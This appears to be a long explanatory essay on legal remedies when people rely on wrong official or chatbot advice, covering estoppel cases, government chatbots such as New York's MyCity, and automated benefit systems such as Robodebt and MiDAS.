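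Claimants who never queried a payment may have another argument. In *Čakarević v Croatia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that Croatia violated a woman's property rights by making her repay unemployment benefit she had received for years after her entitlement ended. Williams explains in *Overpayments* that she succeeded without having checked with anyone, because she had a formal decision in her favour, had acted in good faith, had received no notice of the time limit and had spent the money on basic living costs. British courts have to take such rulings into account, but after *IL* this argument, too, belongs in judicial review.

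### Remedies for official misinformation

Some legal systems have a standing remedy, so the claimant doesn't have to persuade a judge that the outcome would be unfair. Congress created one in 1989 for people in Hansen's position. If a Social Security employee's misinformation about eligibility led someone not to apply for a monthly benefit, the agency must treat them as having applied on the day they were misinformed, or on the day they became eligible if that was later. So if an official wrongly turned a woman away in March and she applied in November, her claim would date from March.

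The detailed rule, 20 CFR 404.633, covers incomplete and misleading information as well as false statements. The agency judges the information against the facts that the person gave the employee and those the employee should have known. It prefers written evidence, such as a letter or a note of the enquiry. It will also consider the claimant's own account of the conversation, including when it happened and whom they spoke to, but won't accept that account without supporting evidence.

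Germany goes further, because its Social Code gives everyone a right to advice about their social rights and duties from the body responsible for the benefit. The social courts have added a claim for restoration (*sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch*). If the body gave wrong advice, or failed to mention an obviously useful option when it had reason to, it must put the person in the position they would have been in with correct advice. For example, it may have to treat a late application as on time. The claimant need not prove that an official was at fault. But the body can do only what the law permits, and it can't treat events outside its control as if they had gone differently. A German court could have helped Hansen by backdating her claim. It probably could not have restored Richmond's pension in this way, because he had in fact earned the money. German law also allows claims for damages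 against public bodies for careless advice.

In Richmond's case, the US Supreme Court listed section 10 of the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947 among the laws by which Congress had chosen to protect people who rely on official advice. Section 10 gives an employer who fails to pay the minimum wage or overtime a complete defence if it relied in good faith on a written ruling or interpretation from the head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, even if a court later finds the ruling wrong. The workers then bear the loss, because they can't recover the unpaid wages, although they may never have heard of the ruling.

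### A letter that nobody decided to send

A written assurance from the right authority may still not protect the person who relies on it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official entered some details into a computer system that produced standard letters. The resulting letter stated that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 from a taxpayer, including interest. He paid it, but the office later pursued him for more interest, arguing that nobody had decided to cancel it.

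The Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires an official to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it. It found that the official had never considered cancelling the interest. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that courts should judge the letter by its effect on a reasonable reader, and that the traditional idea of a decision was becoming outdated as computers took over more official work.

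The outcome of the case depended on whether a decision existed under the tax legislation. The case did not settle whether an automated letter can create a legitimate expectation or an estoppel. It does mean that an official letterhead does not guarantee that a person considered the matter. Government chatbots make this problem more common.

### Is the strict rule justified?

Kennedy's constitutional argument applies only to the US Treasury, but his practical arguments would apply in any country. Most obviously, a rule that always let people keep the money could be expensive, given that officials made 337,000 errors in one year on one British benefit. A strict rule also treats people equally in one respect, since two pensioners with the same earnings get the same pension whatever an official told them. Kennedy also feared that if the government had to honour its employees' mistakes, it would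 let them say less, and that people who could not afford private advice would suffer most.

Marshall answered the concern about cost by arguing that lower courts had entertained estoppel claims for almost 30 years with no noticeable drain on public funds. But the Supreme Court had reversed every successful claim it reviewed, so those years reveal little about what a generous rule would cost. The better evidence against Kennedy's fear that officials would stop giving advice is that Social Security staff still answer questions under the 1989 law, as do German benefit bodies under a much wider duty. Nobody seems to have measured whether either group has become more guarded. Equal treatment can also be argued for either side, since Hansen fared worse than other eligible mothers only because they had happened to ask a better-informed official, or none at all.

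OPM was also better placed to prevent the mistake, because it could have withdrawn an obsolete form far more easily than each pensioner could have checked it against the statute. If the government never pays for such errors, it has less reason to prevent them. Kennedy worried that corrupt officials might invent assurances for their friends, but requiring written evidence, as the Social Security rule does, deals with much of that risk.

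The strict rule is most convincing when a claimant wants future payments that the legislature has decided not to make. It is least convincing when someone met every condition and lost only a filing date, or spent money in good faith after an authority confirmed it was theirs. Richmond's case falls between these. He had no right to the pension at his level of earnings, but he asked the right question in advance and could easily have stopped working when he reached the earnings limit. Compensating him for his actual loss, taking account of the extra wages he earned, would have been fairer than either result open to the Court.

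### When the advice comes from a private assistant

None of these protections extends to a private company's assistant, because each depends on who gave the advice. Richmond lost at the first stage of his case because the people who misinformed him worked for the Navy, not OPM. If one part of the federal government could not bind another, OpenAI can hardly bind a benefits authority. K needed a promise from the DWP. The Social Security rule requires misinformation from the agency's own employee, and the German duty falls on the bodies that run the benefits. An employer that underpays staff because ChatGPT misstated the overtime rules has no written ruling from the Wage and Hour Division to rely on, so it still owes the wages. The user's only claim is against the company behind the assistant, and under current law that claim would probably fail.

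The New South Wales safety regulator seized $80,000 worth of imported fireworks from Inland Fireworks, a business in Parkes, and the company wanted the state's Industrial Relations Commission to review the seizure. Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, reports that the company asked ChatGPT how to lodge its application. A day before the deadline, the company emailed the application to the address ChatGPT supplied. The address did not exist, and the company received no delivery failure notice.

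Commissioner Julian Arndt refused to treat the application as valid or to allow more time. He called the episode "a fairly straightforward demonstration of the risk" of relying on a chatbot without enough checking. The company now faces losing the fireworks and paying more than $100,000 to have them destroyed. It might have lost the review anyway, so the wrong address did not necessarily cause the whole loss, but it did deprive the company of the chance to argue its case. The company's question was about an address rather than a disputed point of law, and the Commission could have answered it in a short phone call.

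Tribunals are sometimes more forgiving, as the Fair Work Commission was with Alyeesha Hall's late claim. But the Commission is a different body with its own rules, and it found Hall blameless. Arndt's remark suggests that a person who relies on an unchecked chatbot answer may find it hard to show they were blameless.

An assistant's recommendation to get professional advice doesn't help the user much either. ChatGPT had told Branden Deysel, whose claim was years late, to consult a lawyer or a union representative. In the decision, quoted by Mondaq, the deputy president noted that Deysel "did not do so" and called the proceedings "hopeless". The recommendation was sound, but it mainly made Deysel look more at fault.

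### Getting an assurance that counts

An assistant's answer gives the user no legal protection, but the assistant can help them get that protection from the body that can provide it. No court has required this help, so it is a matter of the standard of conduct. K succeeded because she had disclosed all the facts, received clear assurances from the department that paid her, and could prove both. An assistant can help with each of these before any money is at stake.

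If a mother asks an assistant whether she can still claim for a son who has just started an apprenticeship, it should tell her that she probably can't. It could then help her write to the DWP through her online universal credit journal, giving her son's age, the name of the course and its start date, and asking whether the payments for him should continue. Williams considers a claimant's position strong if she pointed out the fact that makes the payment wrong and the DWP still confirmed the payment. If she asked only whether her payments were correct, the DWP's assurance would be much weaker. She should keep the reply. If she loses it, or the conversation was by phone, she can ask the DWP for the records it holds about her.

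An assistant's confident answer can do harm here even though it binds nobody. A mother who accepts a wrong "yes" may never ask the DWP, leaving her with no official assurance to rely on when the demand for repayment arrives. If the assistant correctly tells her that the payments are wrong and the DWP insists that they are right, she should send the DWP the rule, because she could hardly claim later to have trusted an assurance she knew was mistaken.

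Keeping a record of wrong advice may not protect the person who relied on it. Richmond had the wrong rule on an official form and still lost. Under rules that strict, an assistant helps more by checking whether the form is out of date than by suggesting that the person keep a copy. For someone in Hansen's position, who has heard from an official or a chatbot that she isn't eligible, the safest course is usually to apply in writing anyway and ask for confirmation of receipt. If she is eligible, the application preserves her filing date. If the authority refuses, she has a formal decision she can challenge, which a conversation would not have given her.

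## Government chatbots and the people who rely on them

Richmond and Hansen got their wrong answers from officials. Someone with the same question today may get the answer from a chatbot, which many public bodies now offer alongside their staff or before people reach them. Most research on these tools comes from the United States, where people can rarely sue the federal government over misinformation. In this section, "duty of care" therefore means a standard of conduct for the public body that deploys the tool.

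### Two federal tools

Two American law professors, Blank and Osofsky, studied how federal agencies use automated tools to explain the law. They looked at every federal agency between 2019 and 2023 and found that many used such tools, according to *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025), a chapter of their book. Their earlier article, *Automated Agencies*, explains that they examined two tools closely and, in autumn 2021, held ten interviews with officials from the immigration service, the tax agency, the student aid office and the General Services Administration, which helps other agencies adopt the technology. They did not interview users.

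Emma, the immigration service's chatbot, lets people type a question in their own words. The software identifies the topic, shows a prepared reply and opens a web page. The tax agency's Interactive Tax Assistant asks a fixed series of questions and ends with a screen headed "Answers". When Blank and Osofsky studied the tools, both gave only prewritten replies that officials had approved. The faults Blank and Osofsky found were therefore not fabrications of the kind language models sometimes produce.

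They call the main fault "simplexity", which occurs when an agency gives a clear, simple explanation of complicated or unsettled law without telling the reader that the law is complicated or unsettled. Simplexity changes only the description of the law, whereas simplifying the law itself would mean changing a statute or regulation.

In one of their examples, a permanent resident of the United States wants to spend eight months abroad looking after a sick relative. She asks Emma whether permanent residents can leave for that long. Emma replies that they are free to travel, and that an absence of less than a year "usually does not affect your permanent resident status". This is correct, but a lawyer would probably have asked about her plans, because she may also want to become a citizen. Citizenship generally requires five years of continuous residence, and under the regulations an absence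 of between six months and a year breaks that continuity unless she can convince the immigration service that it didn't. Emma's reply doesn't mention this. It offers a link about "physical presence" requirements, which leads to a second summary that also leaves out the six-month limit. The limit appears only on a web page that opens underneath.

The tax tool's mistakes can lead people to pay too little tax or too much. It told a hypothetical car salesman that he could deduct the cost of a business degree, although the tax agency has challenged such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others. It told the parents of a hypothetical student that her swimming scholarship was taxable, but that depends on whether the university would cancel the scholarship if she could not compete, and the tool did not check this. An auditor may tell the salesman if he is wrong, but if the parents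 pay tax they don't owe, they will probably never find out.

Blank and Osofsky chose these examples to illustrate a problem, so the examples don't show how often the systems are wrong. Osofsky said in a talk that the systems get answers wrong "a fair number of times" (reported in UNC School of Law, *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain*, 2025). The tax agency's tools alone handle tens of millions of enquiries a year, so even a small error rate would affect many people.

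### Do people rely on the answers?

The officials were very confident in their tools. One told Blank and Osofsky that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had vetted all of it. In that official's view, the tool could go wrong only by matching a question with the wrong reply. But even if lawyers had approved every sentence of Emma's answer about travel, it would still mislead the woman who asked, because they would not have checked whether it included enough for someone about to board a plane.

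Some officials also thought that the public did not really rely on the tools, because the tools gave general information and reliance would begin only when someone filled in a form. This overlooks people who, like Hansen, decide not to fill in the form because of the answer they get. One of these officials confirmed that the agency's tool had no general disclaimer telling users they could not rely on it.

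All the officials agreed that users had no legal right to rely on the tools. Estoppel would rarely help them, and they may not even have a defence against penalties. A taxpayer can avoid some penalties by showing a "reasonable basis" for a claim, but the Interactive Tax Assistant isn't on the regulations' list of sources that count.

Blank and Osofsky object that agencies urge people to use the tools, then leave them to bear the loss when an answer is wrong. Richer people can pay a lawyer to read the statute and write an opinion that may protect them from penalties. People without advisers rely on the simplified version of the law and are the least able to spot what it omits.

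There is little evidence on who uses the tools. Officials said that their agencies did not study users' income, education or other characteristics, and that accountants and lawyers also use the tools. Most users plausibly have no adviser, but nobody has shown this. The objection doesn't really depend on this, though, because users who can't check a poor answer, as an accountant can, are at risk however many accountants use the same tool.

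The agencies have good reasons for offering these tools and keeping the answers short. In 2021 the tax agency's staff answered only 11% of the calls they received, and its printed guidance can run to hundreds of pages. The Interactive Tax Assistant is always available and receives more than 2.5 million visits in a typical year. It also gives consistent answers. The agency built the original version for its own telephone staff, who had been giving callers conflicting advice. For simple questions, such as the filing deadline during the pandemic, the tool gave the correct answer in minutes. Officials also had test results showing that users do not read long replies.

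Blank and Osofsky accept much of this but don't consider automated guidance uniquely bad. The official in Hansen's case was human. That reply justifies offering the tools, but it doesn't justify making users bear the losses when the tools are wrong. The need for brevity doesn't excuse the answer about travel either, because one more sentence about citizenship would have been enough to fix it.

### What the Administrative Conference recommended

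The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, had commissioned part of the research. In June 2022 it adopted twenty recommendations. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) includes these:

- **Disclaimers:** Agencies should make clear that the tool is not human. Where the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts, they should explain the limits of the advice and, if practicable, give access to the underlying law.
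- **Dates:** They should correct the tool promptly, show when they last updated it and keep a public, searchable archive that explains the changes.
- **Records:** Users should be able to obtain a written record of the conversation, with the date and time.
- **Reliance:** Agencies should consider whether relying on the tool in good faith should be a defence against penalties, and announce their position prominently. An agency that thinks it can depart from the tool's answers should say so, including in the written record.

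ACUS also wants the tools to connect users with a person when a question goes unanswered. That would not have helped the permanent resident, who got an answer and had no reason to think it was incomplete.

Blank and Osofsky wanted firmer protection and proposed that a statement the tool makes to everyone, such as Emma's on travel, should bind the agency unless it conflicts with the law. An answer based on facts the user typed in would not bind the agency, because the user might have entered them wrongly or dishonestly, but a user who reasonably relied on it would still have a defence against penalties. The proposal was modest, since a misled taxpayer would still owe the tax. According to UNC School of Law, ACUS did not adopt it and asked agencies only to consider the question.

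Some agencies have since improved their disclaimers and records. The improved records may help users more, because they give them evidence of the exact answer the agency's tool gave and when. K needed the same kind of evidence to hold the DWP to its assurances.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, its portal for city services. A language model wrote the answers, so they could be false as well as incomplete. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, including information on how to avoid violations and fines.

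In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, published their tests of New York City's business chatbot. It wrongly answered that businesses could take their workers' tips and could refuse cash. It also answered that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is legal only in rare circumstances. Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* adds that the chatbot gave a wrong answer on whether employers must tell staff about schedule changes.

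If an employer followed the answer about tips, the workers would be the first to lose money, though they had never used the chatbot. A warning to the user does little to protect them. The journalists' tests show that the chatbot gave these answers, but not how often it did so or whether any employer acted on them.

That same month the city's commissioner for small business, Kevin Kim, alluded to the Air Canada case at a panel discussion. "That can't happen to government," he said, meaning that a government could not risk losing the public's trust. But a person misled by a federal agency is often in a worse legal position than Moffatt was.

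The page had always carried a note that the chatbot might sometimes produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the reports, the city described the chatbot more prominently as a beta product, told users to check its answers using the links provided, and warned them not to treat them as legal or professional advice. THE CITY reports that when journalists then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The new warning also seemed inconsistent with the launch announcement, because it is hard to tell a business how to comply with regulations without giving something very close to legal advice.

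The city improved some answers and seemed to restrict the questions the chatbot would take. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's* (2025) examined the results. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 people rated the answers, 50 of them negatively. The raters were a small, self-selected group, and ratings are a poor test of legal accuracy because users may like a wrong answer. An employer wrongly told that he could keep his workers' tips, for example, might well have rated the answer positively.

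In the city's own review, the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered. When the auditors asked the same question about business waste twice, it refused the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. Small changes in word order, or typing "nyc" instead of "NYC", also affected the response. These failures are annoying, but refusing to answer is much less dangerous than telling people they may do something illegal.

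The city claimed that over 95% of the chatbot's responses were accurate. The auditors objected that the city had divided by the number of prompts recorded, not the larger number of questions asked. Dividing by questions asked gives rates from 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Both calculations use the city's own data, and neither distinguishes mistakes about rubbish collection from mistakes about wages.

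Mayor Zohran Mamdani decided to close the chatbot in January 2026, while looking for savings to reduce a $12 billion budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to* (2026) quotes him calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. According to Smart Cities Dive, state auditors following up on a 2023 audit of the city's wider use of AI found that the city had not completed its work on monitoring accuracy and bias.

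### Social Security's telephone agent

Since April 2025, an AI agent has greeted callers to the national helpline of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* reports that automated self-service handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls in September 2025. That figure does not measure how many callers got a correct answer.

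AARP, which represents older Americans, called the helpline about 25 times. On some calls the agent could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On others it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate payment with different rules. AARP acknowledges that this was not a scientific test. A legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia described a client who asked about a disputed overpayment and instead got information about a pension scheme for railway workers. She also said some callers were cut off when the software treated their question as answered, though she thought the agent had improved dramatically since its launch.

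Callers can say "agent" to ask for a person, so whether they can check an answer depends partly on how long they have to wait. The SSA reported an average speed of answer of 13.3 minutes for June 2025. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), the agency's inspector general found that callers who stayed on hold for a person that month waited 64.5 minutes on average. Waits may have shortened since then. The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* (2026) reports that the SSA's commissioner told Congress the average wait in May 2026 was under five minutes, a figure some experts doubt.

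The SSA inspector general's audit, *SSA's Telephone Metrics*, checked waiting times, but its stated aim did not include checking whether the AI agent's answers were right. The public evidence on their accuracy consists of AARP's 25 calls and some anecdotes.

A wrong answer from the AI agent could cost a claimant more than the same answer from an SSA employee. Under the 1989 law, a person who didn't apply for a benefit because an SSA employee misinformed them can have their claim backdated. Software is not obviously an "employee", so a widow might not qualify if the AI agent wrongly told her she was ineligible. She would also need evidence of what she was told, and a phone call leaves her with nothing in writing. The SSA could solve both problems by treating the agent's statements as its own and sending callers a record on request.

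### State chatbots for food and health benefits

States are now adopting similar tools. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that some are introducing chatbots to answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Florida's legislators have set aside money in the state's 2027 budget for an AI system to check eligibility for food benefits, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on the first stage of unemployment claims. From 2027, Medicaid and the food programme will apply stricter work requirements and check eligibility more often, so more people will have to ask whether they still qualify just after the rules have changed.

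Advocates told Axios that they had seen little evidence of safeguards. Amanda Renteria, who runs the public services non-profit Code for America, recommends trying each system in a few small counties first and watching for sharp falls in eligibility. That would help catch a system that wrongly removes people from a programme, but it could miss a chatbot that wrongly tells people not to apply, because those people would never appear in the eligibility figures. To find them, a state would have to ask the chatbot realistic questions, compare its answers with the rules, and follow up with people who asked about a benefit but did not claim it.

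## What went wrong when benefits decisions were automated

Governments have let software decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit and who must pay one back. Four of these systems did serious harm: Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS, the Dutch system for policing childcare benefits, and a home-care algorithm in Arkansas. None of them used a language model, and a chatbot that gives a wrong answer still leaves the user to decide what to do next. But courts and inquiries have examined these four systems far more closely than any assistant. Here "duty of care" means a standard of conduct, except where the Robodebt claimants argued that their government owed them a legal duty.

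### Robodebt's arithmetic

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so recipients report their earnings every fortnight. The tax office's figures cover much longer periods, often a whole year. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services used those figures to look for people who had under-reported. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first settlement with the victims, describes the method. The software divided a person's income evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person did not explain the difference, the software treated the average as their real income and calculated a debt.

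Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the second half. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. If the tax record shows the job as lasting all year, the software spreads the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
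| Earnings she reports | None needed, as she is not claiming | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent under-reporting | None | A$500 |

She now seems to have hidden A$6,500 of income. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, an income of A$500 would reduce her benefit by A$200, so over 13 fortnights she would appear to owe A$2,600. She owes nothing, even though the annual figure used to calculate the debt is correct.

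The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the Australian government, described the cases of Ms H and Mr S in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Ms H left her job in November 2010 and then claimed a benefit. The tax data showed her working there for the whole year, and the department demanded A$5,874.53. Mr S worked irregular shifts as a security guard and said he had claimed only when he had no work. His supposed debt was A$3,777.43. The department eventually reduced both debts to zero.

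Averaging gives the right answer only when earnings are steady. Professor Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the later Royal Commission and found that almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable incomes (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*). He noted in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Averaging could also work in a recipient's favour, but the department told the Ombudsman that it had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low.

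### How Robodebt lasted four years

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took some of the money from tax refunds and bank accounts.

People could object by supplying their real fortnightly earnings, but many did not know that they needed to. Until 20 January 2017, the department's first letter left out its compliance helpline number and asked people to "confirm" their income. Mr S confirmed his because the annual total was right, and the software then averaged that total. Ms D had her payslips but could not work out where to enter the details. She asked for a reassessment online and received a text at 2 am the next day upholding the debt. A staff member later used her payslips to reduce the debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21.

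Others no longer had the evidence, and some employers had closed. The tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years, but the department was asking about income from as far back as 2010–11.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that heard benefit appeals had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The government kept using it and did not appeal to a court that could have settled whether it was lawful.

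Press reports and complaints had made the problems public by the end of 2016, but the Ombudsman's 2017 report partly shielded the government from criticism. It criticised the letters and the website but accepted that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It also found that another official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the original proposal for ministers in 2015. In November 2019, the government finally conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

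The Australian government then cancelled the debts and promised to refund the money. It also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action, and Justice Murphy approved the settlement in 2021. After the Royal Commission published its report in 2023, some of the claimants used the new evidence to reopen the case. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved up to A$475 million more in compensation. According to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people have registered for a share and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

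Most people who repaid a false debt can choose a fixed A$1,750. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss, and anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the others from mid-2028.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

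The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began deciding unemployment fraud cases in October 2013. It looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. In a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that the software spread a worker's earnings evenly across a three-month period, much as Robodebt did across a year. They also alleged that it sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and automatically found fraud if no answer came within ten days.

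A finding of fraud is much more serious than a finding of overpayment because it requires dishonesty. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state acknowledged a 93% error rate among findings that no human had reviewed. By then, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and it was still checking others. Some of the claims dated back to 2007. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), the unemployment agency wrongly seized people's pay and tax refunds without due process.

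Claimants sued in 2015, and the automatic findings stopped that August. An earlier settlement led the state to reverse findings and refund many people. In January 2024, a judge approved another settlement, for US$20 million. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that it covered about 3,000 people, who were to receive more than the agency had taken from them. The agency had first estimated that the automated findings affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The judge praised the result for those the lawyers could represent, "given the limitations" that Michigan's Supreme Court had set.

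### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch parents receive an advance towards childcare costs, and the tax authority checks the claim later. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule, so a family that had received €10,000 but could not prove it had paid the last €200 of its own share might have to return the whole €10,000. Officials used a risk-scoring model to help choose which claims to examine.

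NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) puts too much blame on the algorithm for the false accusations against thousands of parents. The algorithm helped determine whom officials investigated, but the officials applied the all-or-nothing rule themselves. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld that rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed before then had little chance of winning.

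The scandal became public in 2018, and compensation is still incomplete. By February 2024, the government had taken over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts and arrears, most of it for victims. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) announced that the last full assessments were finished but that some parents had long been waiting for additional damages. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the ministry, despite officials' warnings, had paid €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, a total of at least €600 million.

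### Home care in Arkansas

In Arkansas, Medicaid pays for carers to help severely disabled people at home. Nurses used to assess how many hours each person needed. The state replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a set allowance of care. In a 2016 order, federal judge D.P. Marshall named two of the people whose care the state reduced: Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease.

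Ledgerwood and other claimants sued the state, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours of care by an average of 43%, leaving too few to meet their needs, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Litigation also exposed coding mistakes, including one that affected people with cerebral palsy. The state wanted the claimants to use its internal appeals first, but the Arkansas Supreme Court held that they did not have to. The court upheld a temporary order that stopped the cuts to their care but did not award them any money.

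The state stopped using that algorithm in 2018. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the claimants' side, describes a simpler successor that found 30% of people on the programme entirely ineligible. Many of them lost their care before they could appeal, although the claimants' representatives had told the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

### Separating the causes

Averaging was only part of what went wrong with Robodebt. The department's staff had sometimes averaged incomes before, but only as a last resort, after asking the recipient for payslips and, if necessary, using legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Under Robodebt, the department normally used averaging when someone didn't reply, and it planned about 783,000 checks in 2016–17, compared with about 20,000 a year under the manual system. When an average differed from the income someone had reported,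 the department had good reason to ask about the difference, but it was wrong to treat the average as the person's actual income.

That mistake did so much damage because the department also shifted the burden of proof onto the people it accused of owing money. A witness quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* objected that people now had "to prove their innocence". Failing to reply is weak evidence of a debt. One woman, Ms B, was abroad when the letters went to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. Another, Ms G, learned of her debt days before giving birth and then had a sick baby in hospital. Staff later cut their debts by about four-fifths. The Dutch rule put a similar burden on parents, and the penalty for a missing receipt was far larger.

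Poor explanations made the burden harder to meet. Mr S could not have known that confirming a correct figure would hurt him unless someone had told him about averaging. Ms D did not understand why staff had reduced her debt. Clearer letters would have helped people who read them and had kept their payslips, but they would not have made the debts lawful.

Michigan's 93% error rate is a strong reason for human review, but having a person involved is not enough. A compliance officer checked Ms H's case by hand and wrongly concluded that she had worked all year. Dutch officials and judges also saw the parents' files. Reviewers have to be willing to gather missing facts and free to reject the result. During Robodebt's first year, staff applied the new approach by hand. Everyone who responded spoke to an officer who could listen and guide them, until the automated version removed that conversation.

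The department also ignored warnings, which explains how long the harm lasted better than how it began. If it had acted on the tribunal's decisions in early 2017, it would have spared people more than two years of false debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that agencies using automated decisions explain them in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and publish the underlying rules.

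### Decisions and advice

An assistant that only gives advice lacks the coercive power that made Robodebt so frightening. It can't take money from anyone's tax refund, and a user who doubts its answer can ignore it. Its advice changes a person's legal position only if they act on it or fail to act because of it, whereas an automated decision does so even if they never read it.

An AI assistant can also make Robodebt's mistake of filling in missing facts. Suppose a woman who earned A$13,000 last year asks whether she was entitled to her benefit, and gives only that annual figure. An assistant that divides it by 26 to estimate her fortnightly income will repeat Robodebt's error and may persuade her to repay money she doesn't owe. It could avoid this by asking when she earned the money. Asking takes one more message, whereas the department would have had to write to an employer, so an assistant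 has less excuse for guessing.

A single error can also reach many people, as it did in Robodebt. If an assistant's library contains an old income limit, everyone near the limit may get the wrong answer. The error may be harder to spot than Robodebt's because an assistant's answers can change with the wording of the question, as those of New York's business chatbot did. It is also harder to put right. The Australian government had records of whose money it had taken, but a provider usually cannot tell which users acted on its answers, even if it has records of the conversations.

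Robodebt's early letters omitted the right phone number, which made it harder for people to reach the staff who could correct a debt. A general-purpose assistant usually has no such staff, so the user needs to know which outside body can look into their case.

Unexplained notices are a less useful comparison because assistants readily give reasons, though these can miss the point, as they did in the Aldi case. An assistant also doesn't shift the legal burden of proof, but someone wrongly told "you don't qualify" has to discover the error independently, which is a similar burden in practice.

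Any organisation that runs an assistant can fail to heed warnings about it. New York kept its chatbot running, with some changes, for almost two years after journalists reported its mistakes.

Bad advice is in one way more dangerous than a bad decision, because it is harder for people to notice. Robodebt sent letters to hundreds of thousands of people, who complained, appealed and eventually sued. The Ombudsman received 835 approaches about the benefits service in July 2016 and 1,563 in January 2017. If an assistant wrongly tells people not to claim, they receive no demand and have no decision to appeal, so most will never know that they lost anything.

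The legal remedies don't transfer easily to private providers either. The Robodebt claimants argued that the government owed them a legal duty of care, but Murphy doubted they could establish one. He thought many had a good claim for unjust enrichment, which makes a party return money it had no right to receive. The 2026 settlement added a claim for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which officials know they are acting unlawfully or don't care whether they are. A private provider is not a public official, and it doesn't receive the benefit its user failed to claim.

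Advising can come close to deciding. Mr S's debt began when he accepted a figure on a screen. An assistant that fills in a benefit form and asks the user to approve it could produce the same result, leaving the user formally responsible for an assumption they never noticed. Almost all the lessons of automated decisions apply to this kind of task. The assistant should show which figures came from the user and which it estimated.

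### People make mistakes too

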